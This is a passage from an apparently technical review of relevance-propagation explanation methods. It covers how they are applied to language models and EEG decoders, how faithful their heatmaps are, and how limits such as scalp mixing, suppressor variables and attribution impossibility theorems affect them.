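| Model | Token vectors between layers | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
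| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was closer in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. This is much stronger support than the Arctic example because the researchers performed the swaps that the scores were meant to predict. However, agreement was only moderate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested.

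We can learn little from the results about how LRP should treat attention, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special attention rule. The gains came from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates. Ali and colleagues had also found that most of the improvement in their heatmaps came from the normalization rule.

RelP needs pairs of prompts that differ in one known respect to estimate the effect of a swap. Such pairs are easy to write with simple sentences, but an EEG recording of left-fist movement differs from one of right-fist movement in many ways besides the fist used.

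### Neurons for a particular language

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons that LLaMA 2 needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They used AttnLRP to score the feed-forward neurons on many texts in each language. They then calculated the kurtosis of each neuron's scores, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

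Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance, because a neuron with large, steady relevance in every Vietnamese text would have low kurtosis and the method would miss it.

To test their selection, Le and Li set the chosen neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
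|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons selected for English and Vietnamese lowered scores far more than removing random neurons, which confirms that the selected neurons matter. The evidence that they are language-specific is weaker, because removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points but also lowered the English score by 10.6. For Chinese, the selection failed the test, because removing random neurons lowered the score more than removing the selected ones did.

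The pattern changed on open-ended questions, where GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons now clearly lowered the Chinese grade, from 2.4 to 1.5, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 2.2. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English grade by 1.1 and the Vietnamese grade by only 0.2, though the Vietnamese grade started at just 1.9.

Le and Li got their most selective result in the chat version of the model, where they reused the same neurons without a new search. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered scores by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. Removing neurons chosen by an older method, which selects them by how often they are active, had almost no effect in either version, so relevance was at least a better basis for selection than activity.

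### Scoring every head and neuron at once

Jantsch and colleagues also used LTP, the close relative of AttnLRP that scored well on input tokens, to rank all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the ranking as they had for input tokens, by removing the highest-ranked components or keeping only those.

On factual statements, LTP's combined score was 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. On the task of identifying who receives an object, ranking by activation size scored highest at 92.9, and LTP came second with 86.9. Scores can exceed 100 because a model reduced to its most helpful components can give the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. On the recipient task, the probability of the right name rose to more than 140% of its original value, then fell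 as components that reduce it were added back.

These tests set components to zero, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with exact activation patching. Across 1,024 attention heads and 200 prompts, the correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to roughly 900 heads that had almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise. Among the remaining heads, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. These results support using LTP to identify the most important heads, but not to rank the rest.

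LTP is also much faster than activation patching on long texts. On questions about a passage, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. But because LTP explains only the logit of the correct word, it can miss heads that suppress or promote competing words.

The best way for LTP to divide relevance depended on whether it was ranking input tokens or model components. For input tokens, LTP did best when 50% to 70% of the relevance went through the values and the ungated part of the feed-forward layers, which carry the content that the model moves. For components, it did best when about 20% went through these parts and the other 80% went to the queries, keys and gates, which control that movement. AttnLRP's equal split is a compromise between the two.

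### Steering a model by its relevance

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images or sound, sometimes describe things that are not there. One suspected cause is that they rely too much on the text and on learned language patterns. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to correct this while the model is writing its answer.

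Before the model commits to each token, their method, LIME, makes small changes to the keys and values in every layer. It chooses these changes by minimising

−(1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} log s_i + λ · D

P is the set of image or sound tokens, and s_i is token i's share of the relevance after a softmax over all input tokens. D measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from their original values, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes that shift. After five to seven rounds of adjustment, the model produces the token and LIME discards the changes. The model's weights stay the same.

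LIME raised the average accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs from 79.8% to 87.9%. In the model's captions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

Allouche and Keshet report that the image's share of relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17. LIME directly optimises this share, so the increase doesn't show that the model looked at the picture more. A better test kept the procedure the same and changed only which tokens should gain or lose relevance:

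| Target of the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 83.2% |
| More relevance for random tokens | 83.4% |
| More relevance for the whole image | 90.4% |
| More relevance for the object's region | 92.1% |
| Less relevance for the whole image | 82.7% |
| Less relevance for the object's region | 79.8% |

The effects are in the expected direction, and the random control shows that not every disturbance of this kind helps. All the questions in this test concerned objects that were present, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would also have raised accuracy. That tendency could not explain the overall gain, because the main benchmark also includes absent objects. The intervention confirms that relevance is useful for steering the model, but it does not test the scores of individual tokens.

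With seven rounds of adjustment, LIME made LLaVA-1.5-7B generate text 9.4 times more slowly. On one part of the benchmark, LIME reached 90.3%, while a competing method, MemVR, reached 88.5% and slowed generation by only 4%.

### From a ranking to an explanation

A correct ranking shows which components an output depends on, but not what those components compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents both a ranking and an explanation, and the evidence for the ranking is stronger.

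Researchers applied RelP to single feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. Keeping about 200 neurons and fixing the rest at their average activation preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, while fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. The neurons were chosen on one set of sentences and tested on another, so this is good evidence that the ranking found the neurons that matter for agreement. The experiment doesn't show how these neurons represent the subject, or how they carry the information that it is singular or plural past the nouns between it and the verb.

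Arora and colleagues also used RelP to explain how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. This time they used no second prompt and compared each activation with zero, so a neuron's RelP score is its relevance. They found 257 neurons with high scores, read automatically generated descriptions of them, and sorted the 23 that seemed meaningful into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital".

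Unlike a ranking, this explanation predicts how changing a group's activations will affect the answer. If one group represents Texas, suppressing it should make the model name the capital of a different state, and it did. If the group were merely important to the answer, suppressing it could have produced any wrong answer. Changing the activations of the other groups also altered the answer as expected, except for "state", which left the model's top answer unchanged. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

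The proposed steps from Dallas to Austin therefore have some experimental support. However, the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also had high relevance.

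## What a heatmap can verify about a decision

People who check a model's decision with a heatmap usually want to establish one of three claims: that the model used a certain input, that it used it for the right reason, or that it used nothing improper. For a network that distinguishes left-fist from right-fist movement, the claims might be that it used the electrodes over the hand area, that it detected hand-related brain activity there, and that it did not also use eye movements.

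By definition, a faithful heatmap supports the claim that the model used an input. It supports claims about the reason for the decision only indirectly, because it shows where the evidence was but not what produced it. It cannot establish that the model never uses improper cues, because it explains one output for one recording, and that claim covers every recording the model might receive and every cue that might influence it.

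Whether a reason is right also depends on the task. Širca and colleagues count the electrodes at the front of the head as relevant when a model has to tell open eyes from closed ones, partly because those electrodes record blinks. If the task were to detect imagined hand movement, blinks would be artifacts.

A model shows Clever Hans behaviour, also called shortcut learning, if it bases its answers on a cue that merely accompanies the intended signal. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

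The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine an image classifier that recognised horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a text tag naming their source, and the heatmaps for these photographs highlighted the tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it identified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of the car.

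The heatmaps suggested that the classifier used the tag, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Anyone could see that this was the wrong reason, because text is not part of a horse. But only one in five horse photographs carried the tag, so a user who inspected ten at random had an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no tag. If one in a hundred had carried it, the chance would have been 90%.

### A heartbeat as a known answer

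Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues applied AttnLRP to LaBraM, where the right reason for a decision is much harder to recognise. They trained the model in three ways: fine-tuning all its weights, freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small prediction network on top, and training the whole model from random weights. They repeated each five times, because randomness in training can change what a model learns, and tested every model on people whose recordings it had not seen.

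They began with heartbeats, which appear most strongly at the electrodes nearest the heart, so they knew where the relevance should be. Using recordings from 41 people, they fine-tuned LaBraM to classify each of the 800 time points in a four-second window by whether it fell within a 20-millisecond interval around a heartbeat's main peak. Balanced accuracy was 75%. In every run, the relevance was concentrated at Iz, an electrode low on the back of the head and the closest to the heart in that cap. The runs differed only in the sign of the relevance, which the next section discusses.

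This result is easy to interpret because the researchers knew the right signal and where it should be strongest. But the test is also fairly easy to pass, because large voltages tend to receive high relevance whatever a network has learned. The team did not compare the map with one from a copy of the network with scrambled weights.

### Left fist or right fist

For the movement task, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used public recordings from 106 people. A marker on the left or right of a screen showed each person which fist to use, and the model had to identify the side from four seconds of EEG.

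| Method | Balanced accuracy, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| LaBraM, fine-tuned | 62.5% ± 10.7 |
| LaBraM, from random weights | 51.0% ± 1.8 |
| LaBraM, pretrained weights frozen | 50.2% ± 1.0 |
| Spatial filters and a linear classifier | 57.6% ± 2.0 |

Of the five runs with fine-tuned models, two exceeded 70% and the other three did little better than guessing, a difference the average does not show.

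In models with near-chance accuracy, most of the relevance fell on electrodes near the eyes. Across all 15 runs, the electrode AF7, near the left eye, received a median of 4.7% of the total relevance, compared with about 1.3% for the other electrodes. The two successful models instead relied on electrodes at the front and side of the head, mainly on one side. The share of relevance at one of these electrodes, FT7, had a rank correlation of 0.825 with test accuracy. The runs used three training methods and only two succeeded, so this correlation may partly reflect differences between the methods.

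Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues interpret both patterns as signs of Clever Hans behaviour. The marker draws the eyes to one side, which could explain the relevance near the eyes. The outermost electrodes used by the successful models are closer to the parts of the motor cortex linked to eye movements than to the part that controls the hand.

The interpretation is less convincing for the models with near-chance accuracy. If the marker draws everyone's eyes to the same side, a model that detects this should also work on new people. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, distinguish shortcut learning from overfitting on this basis. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on test data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere, whereas an overfitted model already fails on the test data.

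By that definition, the models that performed near chance were overfitted, as Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suspect. These models may have memorised eye artifacts specific to the people in the training set. The successful models are better candidates for Clever Hans behaviour, because whatever they used also worked on new people.

### A removal test for a signed logit

The team tested whether the heatmaps were faithful by removing electrodes in order of relevance. The usual AOPC score assumes that removing evidence lowers the logit. Their model has one logit, whose sign gives the decision (for example, positive for right and negative for left), so removing evidence for "left" raises the logit.

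They made two changes. For a negative decision, they removed the electrodes with the most negative relevance first. They also multiplied each recording's result by the sign of its original logit:

AOPC_signed = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨sign(f(x)) · Σ_{k=1…L} (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩

Suppose the logit is −3 and three electrodes have relevance of −2, −1.5 and 0.5. If removing an electrode subtracts exactly its relevance from the logit, removing the first two changes the logit to −1 and then to 0.5. Subtracting each of these from the original logit gives −2 and −3.5, which sum to −5.5. Multiplying by −1 and dividing by 3 gives a score of 1.83. Without the change of sign, the score would be −1.83 and would cancel an equally good result for a positive decision.

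The team ran this test on the best of the five fine-tuned models, using 596 test recordings and removing ten electrodes from each. They compared heatmaps made for each recording with a single order taken from the average heatmap:

| Order of removal | Score |
|---|---|
| LRP, separate order for each recording | 0.804 |
| LRP, one order from the average map | 0.393 |
| Gradient×Input, separate order for each recording | 0.340 |
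| Gradient×Input, one order from the average map | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.052 |

LRP scored more than twice as high as Gradient×Input and about 15 times as high as a random order. This is good evidence that its heatmaps identify electrodes this model depends on. The average map, the kind papers usually print, scored half as high as the individual maps, so it is a weaker guide to any single decision.

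The test is limited to one trained model and removes electrodes only in order from most to least relevant. SmoothGrad looked misleadingly good on images when tested in that order. The team also replaced each removed signal with the recording's average value, which leaves a nearly flat line that a real electrode would rarely produce. But the low score for random removal suggests that flat lines alone had little effect here.

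### Retraining without the suspected electrodes

The next test asked whether LaBraM could learn the task without the electrodes that the successful models had used. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues selected five on the left side of the head (T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5) and their five counterparts on the right. They then trained 20 new models with all the electrodes, 20 with only these ten and 20 without them:

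| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Only the ten suspected | 63.5% | – |
| All except the ten suspected | 58.4% | 53.0% |

The difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant (p = .028). The medians make it look larger than it is, because training tends either to succeed, with around 75% accuracy, or to fail, with accuracy near chance. Removing the ten electrodes made success less common, which moved the median from the successful group to the failed one. A randomly chosen model with all the electrodes beat a randomly chosen model without the ten about 70% of the time. A quarter of the models without them still reached about 61% or more, so the other electrodes carry some usable information.

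The ten electrodes alone were nearly as good as all 64. That supports the heatmaps, which had highlighted this area. Removing ten other electrodes, such as those directly over the hand area, would have been a useful control to test whether they mattered as much.

These results establish that LaBraM's success depends largely on signals recorded at those sites, but not where the signals come from. During a sideways glance, the turning eyeballs change the voltage at the sides of the head, and the brain areas that move the eyes and face are close by. Some of the same electrodes lie over jaw muscles and also pick up activity from the brain's hand area. Removing an electrode removes all of these signals, so neither the removal test nor retraining can separate them.

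### The same dataset in other models

Širca and colleagues found further signs of eye artifacts in the same public dataset, using six networks and a different test. Their version of the task had four classes, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. After training, they set groups of electrodes to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. One group covered the motor areas, where signals from the hand should be strongest. The control group covered the front of the head and the middle of the back.

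The table shows the loss in percentage points for imagined movement in this dataset and for real movement in another one, called High-Gamma:

| Model | Public dataset, motor group | Public dataset, control group | High-Gamma, motor group | High-Gamma, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 2.4 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 5.5 |
| NeuroRVQ | 2.7 | 7.8 | 25.7 | 4.4 |
| REVE | 2.4 | 4.9 | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| BrainOmni | 7.2 | 9.8 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
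| CBraMod | 6.5 | 7.0 | 25.1 | 9.7 |
| EEGNet | 2.3 | 5.8 | 30.5 | 9.4 |

On High-Gamma, every model depended mainly on the motor areas, as it should. In the public dataset, removing the control electrodes reduced performance more than removing the motor electrodes did, for all six models on imagined movement and for three of them on real movement. Širca and colleagues attribute this to eye movements, which an earlier study had identified as a problem in these recordings.

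LaBraM reached 52.6% on the imagined-movement task, again on people who were not in its training data. The cues at the control electrodes therefore carry over to new people. This is another reason to doubt that eye movements alone explain the failed models of Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues. Some of these cues may come from the visual cortex instead of the eyes, because the control group includes electrodes at the back of the head that pick up the brain's response to the marker. Reliance on the motor group would not prove that a model used activity related to the hand either, since that group contains six of the ten electrodes that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suspected.

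Širca and colleagues left this dataset's movement tasks out of their heatmap analysis because of the contamination. Their maps for other data mostly looked plausible, with relevance over the motor areas for movement and at the back of the head for responses to visual stimuli. But on a Korean dataset of imagined left- and right-hand movement, the maps for LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and EEGNet, though not those for REVE and CBraMod, also had relevance at the front of the head, which may reflect eye movements.

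The maps matched the removal results only loosely. On the Korean data, EEGNet had frontal relevance but lost just 1.7 points without the control electrodes, while CBraMod had no frontal relevance and lost 7.3. The mismatch may come partly from the back electrodes in the control group and partly from setting removed electrodes to zero, which some models handle badly. When Širca and colleagues deleted the motor-area electrodes from LaBraM's input instead of setting them to zero, the model lost 23.9 points on High-Gamma rather than 32.3.

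In another test, the team replaced the signals at the main electrodes for visual responses with noise. The maps for REVE and NeuroRVQ still centred on the back of the head. Neighbouring electrodes may have supplied the remaining evidence, but a reader could not tell from the map that the most important signals were gone. This supports the team's view that a plausible map is not enough evidence.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

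Eye movements are among the first things an EEG researcher suspects, especially when a marker appears on one side of a screen. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when users do not know what to look for.

They trained image networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

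They then compared heatmaps from four methods, none of which was LRP. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, measured with SSIM, a similarity index where 1 means identical. The ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
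| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it, so a user could easily conclude wrongly that the network used it. The blurred background was hard to detect in the heatmaps even for someone who knew about it, because it has no distinct shape. An EEG cue may be just as hard to see if it is a slight change in muscle tension across many electrodes.

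On untagged images, three of the methods gave clearly different heatmaps for the two networks. This difference would not help most users, who have no second network to compare with. A heatmap also cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, people who had not heard about the cues gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had heard about the cues, the medians were again 4 and 3, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. Only a method that tests for a concept named by the user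 lowered this group's median to 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues more optimistically that some may. If LRP is more faithful than the methods in the 2022 tests, it might also raise fewer false alarms. But no method can avoid the problem of the untagged image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to choose inputs that contain the suspected cue and to explain the class associated with it. For the fist task, that would mean explaining the evidence for "left" in recordings with a clear glance to the left.

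Users can also compare many heatmaps to look for cues they had not thought of. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps with similar patterns, so that a person could inspect a few typical examples instead of thousands of images. Grouping works best when a cue appears often and in a consistent place, as the source tag did.

If researchers know where improper cues are in an image, they can use relevance to suppress their influence. Bassi and colleagues added a circle, square or triangle to the background of dog photographs, with a different shape for each breed. An ordinary classifier correctly identified 192 of 201 test photographs when the shapes matched the breed, 89 when there were no shapes, and 10 when the shapes matched the wrong breed. This drop in accuracy shows that the classifier relied on the shapes, and no heatmap was needed to find that out.

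The team then trained a classifier with a penalty for LRP relevance in the background. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.55 in all three tests. On chest X-rays with planted shapes, the score was 0.775 in all three. Penalising Gradient×Input relevance instead of LRP relevance worked for the dog images but not for the X-rays, where misleading shapes lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.42.

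This success depends on a mask that separates the subject of each picture from its background. The penalty does nothing about misleading cues inside the mask. No such mask exists for EEG, because signals from the eyes and the brain mix at every electrode.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply to LRP?

Adebayo and colleagues showed that several methods fail in practice. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods can fail in principle. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

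Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

A linear method scores separate parts of a model separately. If the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score must equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to decide from an input's score whether a small increase in that input would raise the output. The theorem states that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing:

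specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent. For a fair coin toss, both equal 1/2.

Three models with a single input show why. Each gives an output of 0 for the baseline input of 0 and an output of 1 for the actual input of 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1:

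| Model | Complete method | Effect of a small increase above 1 | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at an input of 0.5, then falls | 1 | Output falls | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at an input of 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | No change | 0 |

The last column shows that LRP-0 is not complete in this sense. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input, so here it gives the slope at the actual input. The bias terms, which allow the second and third models to bend at 0.5, absorb the rest of the relevance. Without biases, LRP-0's scores would add up to the output, but the network could not represent those two models, so the theorem's flexibility condition would fail instead of completeness.

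The theorem also does not cover other LRP rules. The γ-rule is not linear. For a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ with inputs of 2 and 1, it gave the inputs relevances of 1.67 and −0.67, but if applied to x₁ and −x₂ separately, it would give 2 and −1. AttnLRP is not complete, because the softmax can absorb or add relevance.

The theorem therefore does not prove that LRP is no better than guessing, but that does not make LRP reliable. In the third model, LRP-0 gives the input a relevance of zero, even though setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. If that input were an eye movement, the heatmap would be blank there even though the decision depended entirely on it. With γ = 0.25, the relevance would be 0.56. A blank area in an LRP heatmap may result from the chosen rule and does not prove that the model ignored the signal there.

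AttnLRP can also make the opposite mistake of giving positive relevance to an input that can change without affecting the output, as it did in the earlier normalization example.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested for the problem in networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was demanding because it concerned the effect of changing single pixels. Heatmap users more often ask about whole regions or electrodes, but the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

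*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another theorem, about inputs that carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring electrodes do. No ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means that every pair of inputs is ordered. Suppose two equally accurate models use neighbouring electrodes, one relying more on T7 and the other on FT7. A faithful ranking would put T7 first for one model and FT7 first for the other, so it would not be stable. Keeping the same ranking for both models would mean being wrong about one of them or leaving the two electrodes tied. LRP cannot avoid this conflict. A heatmap can show which electrode one trained model used more, but another training run may produce a model that relies more on the neighbouring electrode.

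Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, a user might ask whether changing one input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula implies that five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time. They estimate that testing ten inputs that may act together would take about 20,000 trials.

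Many EEG questions can be answered with a few dozen runs of the model. For example, to find out whether a decision depends on ten suspected electrodes as a group, a researcher can replace all ten signals with those from another recording in each run and see whether the decision changes. LRP's heatmap helps the researcher choose which electrodes to test.

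## Why EEG heatmaps are hard to read

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfectly faithful heatmap, in which each score reflects exactly how the model used the voltage at one electrode and one moment. The voltage mixes signals from many places, the model may use an electrode that carries no information about the task, and a published map condenses thousands of scores into a few dozen. EEG readers also lack the kind of everyday knowledge that let people notice the model's reliance on the source tag in the horse photographs.

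### Mixing at the scalp

Electric currents from the brain spread through tissue, skull and skin on their way to the electrodes, an effect called volume conduction. Each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of many sources, and each source reaches many electrodes. With s for the activity of the sources and A for the weights, the voltages are

x = A s

Suppose a source at the front of the brain has an activity of 2 and a rhythm at the back has an activity of 10. An electrode on the forehead picks up 90% of the first and 30% of the second, so it records 1.8 + 3 = 4.8. If a model relies on this electrode, a faithful heatmap highlights the forehead, even though more than 60% of the voltage recorded there comes from the back of the brain.

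Schaworonkow and Nikulin (2022), in *Is sensor space analysis good enough?*, measured this mixing in recordings of 181 people at rest. They extracted ten alpha rhythms from each person's EEG and calculated M_ij, the share of rhythm i in the signal at electrode j. They then summarised how mixed each electrode was:

C_j = −Σ_i M_ij log M_ij

This number is 0 if one rhythm supplies the whole signal and 2.3 if all ten contribute equally. Signals from electrodes at the back of the head were less mixed, because the strong rhythm of the visual areas dominates there. Central electrodes, where researchers look for activity related to movement, picked up many different rhythms. At some frontal electrodes, most of the alpha activity could come from the back of the head.

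A common remedy is to subtract the average of the surrounding electrodes from each electrode's signal, which emphasises local activity. This reduces the mixing but does not always remove it. In one person, the rhythm from the back of the head was so strong that it still appeared at C3, over the hand area of the left hemisphere, after the subtraction.

*Source-Modeling Auditory Processes of EEG Data Using EEGLAB and Brainstorm* explains that a single EEG channel picks up signals from an unknown number of sources, some distant and some outside the brain.

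Preprocessing mixes the signals further. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues subtracted the average signal of all electrodes from each electrode's signal, as many EEG researchers do. With 64 electrodes, a deflection of 64 microvolts at one electrode then lowers all the others by 1 microvolt. Grouping electrodes into regions does not undo the mixing. The review *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography* describes the problem as especially severe in studies that average several EEG channels, and notes that studies of electrode clusters have produced inconsistent results.

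In *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) warn that scores for single electrodes can also mislead because the signals at different electrodes are strongly correlated. They propose mapping the scores onto brain sources, as discussed in the next section.

### Electrodes that only cancel noise

A heatmap can also highlight an electrode that carries no information about the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two electrodes in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first electrode records the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second voltage from the first to remove the noise, so it relies on both electrodes.

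If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, an electrode that picks up both records 3, and one that picks up only the noise records 2. With weights of 1 and −1, the model outputs 1, and LRP-0 assigns the electrodes relevance of 3 and −2. The second electrode's relevance is large in magnitude, even though nobody could detect the signal from that electrode alone. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.

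The scores depend on the noise as well as the signal. If the noise is −2, the electrodes record −1 and −2. The output is still 1, but the relevance scores are now −1 and 2. The electrode that records the signal seems to be evidence against the correct decision, and the one that records only noise seems to be evidence for it.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative electrode. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination raises the correlation to 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Suppression can also occur across time. A model that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus, so a time course could show high relevance in that earlier period.

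Relevance near the eyes is ambiguous because it can come from a shortcut or from sensible noise removal. A model may use eye movements to predict which way a marker drew the person's gaze, or it may use the electrodes near the eyes to subtract blinks from the rest of the recording.

Training a model on only the suspected electrodes can help distinguish suppressors from electrodes that carry a signal, because suppressors with no signal to clean up leave accuracy at chance. In the fist experiment, a model trained on only the ten suspected electrodes reached 63.5% accuracy, so they cannot all have been suppressors.

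#### What removal tests can detect

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for how various explanation methods behave on a problem of this kind. It counts a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. By that standard, most of the methods it studies, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, wrongly credit the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists LRP among the methods that make this error.

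Removal tests do not reveal the error. Setting the second electrode to zero in the example changes the output from 1 to 3 when the noise is 2, and from 1 to −1 when the noise is −2. The model depends on this electrode, so a heatmap that highlights it scores well on the test. Wilming and colleagues proved that the test assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise at the two electrodes is correlated.

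Whether this criticism holds depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. The heatmap correctly shows the first. Someone who wants to know whether a decoder will keep working if the second electrode comes loose needs to see that electrode's relevance of −2. But this relevance doesn't show that the brain activity of interest reaches the electrode. Suppressors are therefore a bigger problem for researchers who use a heatmap to learn about the brain than for those who use it to check a model.

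#### Correcting for suppressors

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. They multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix of the recordings, Σ_x, to obtain an activation pattern:

a ∝ Σ_x w

If the signal is always 1 or −1 and the noise 2 or −2, independently of each other, the first electrode has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The pattern is then

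(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly shows the signal only at the first electrode. Unlike the sign of a weight, the pattern's sign also shows which condition goes with more activity at an electrode.

Deep Taylor Decomposition could give the same answer if the root point were the noise itself, (2, 2), which would give the electrodes relevances of 1 and 0. But the user would have to estimate the noise from the data, and the usual LRP rules use only the model and the input.

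Correcting a nonlinear model is harder. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and shared noise d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best model computes

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁ s₂

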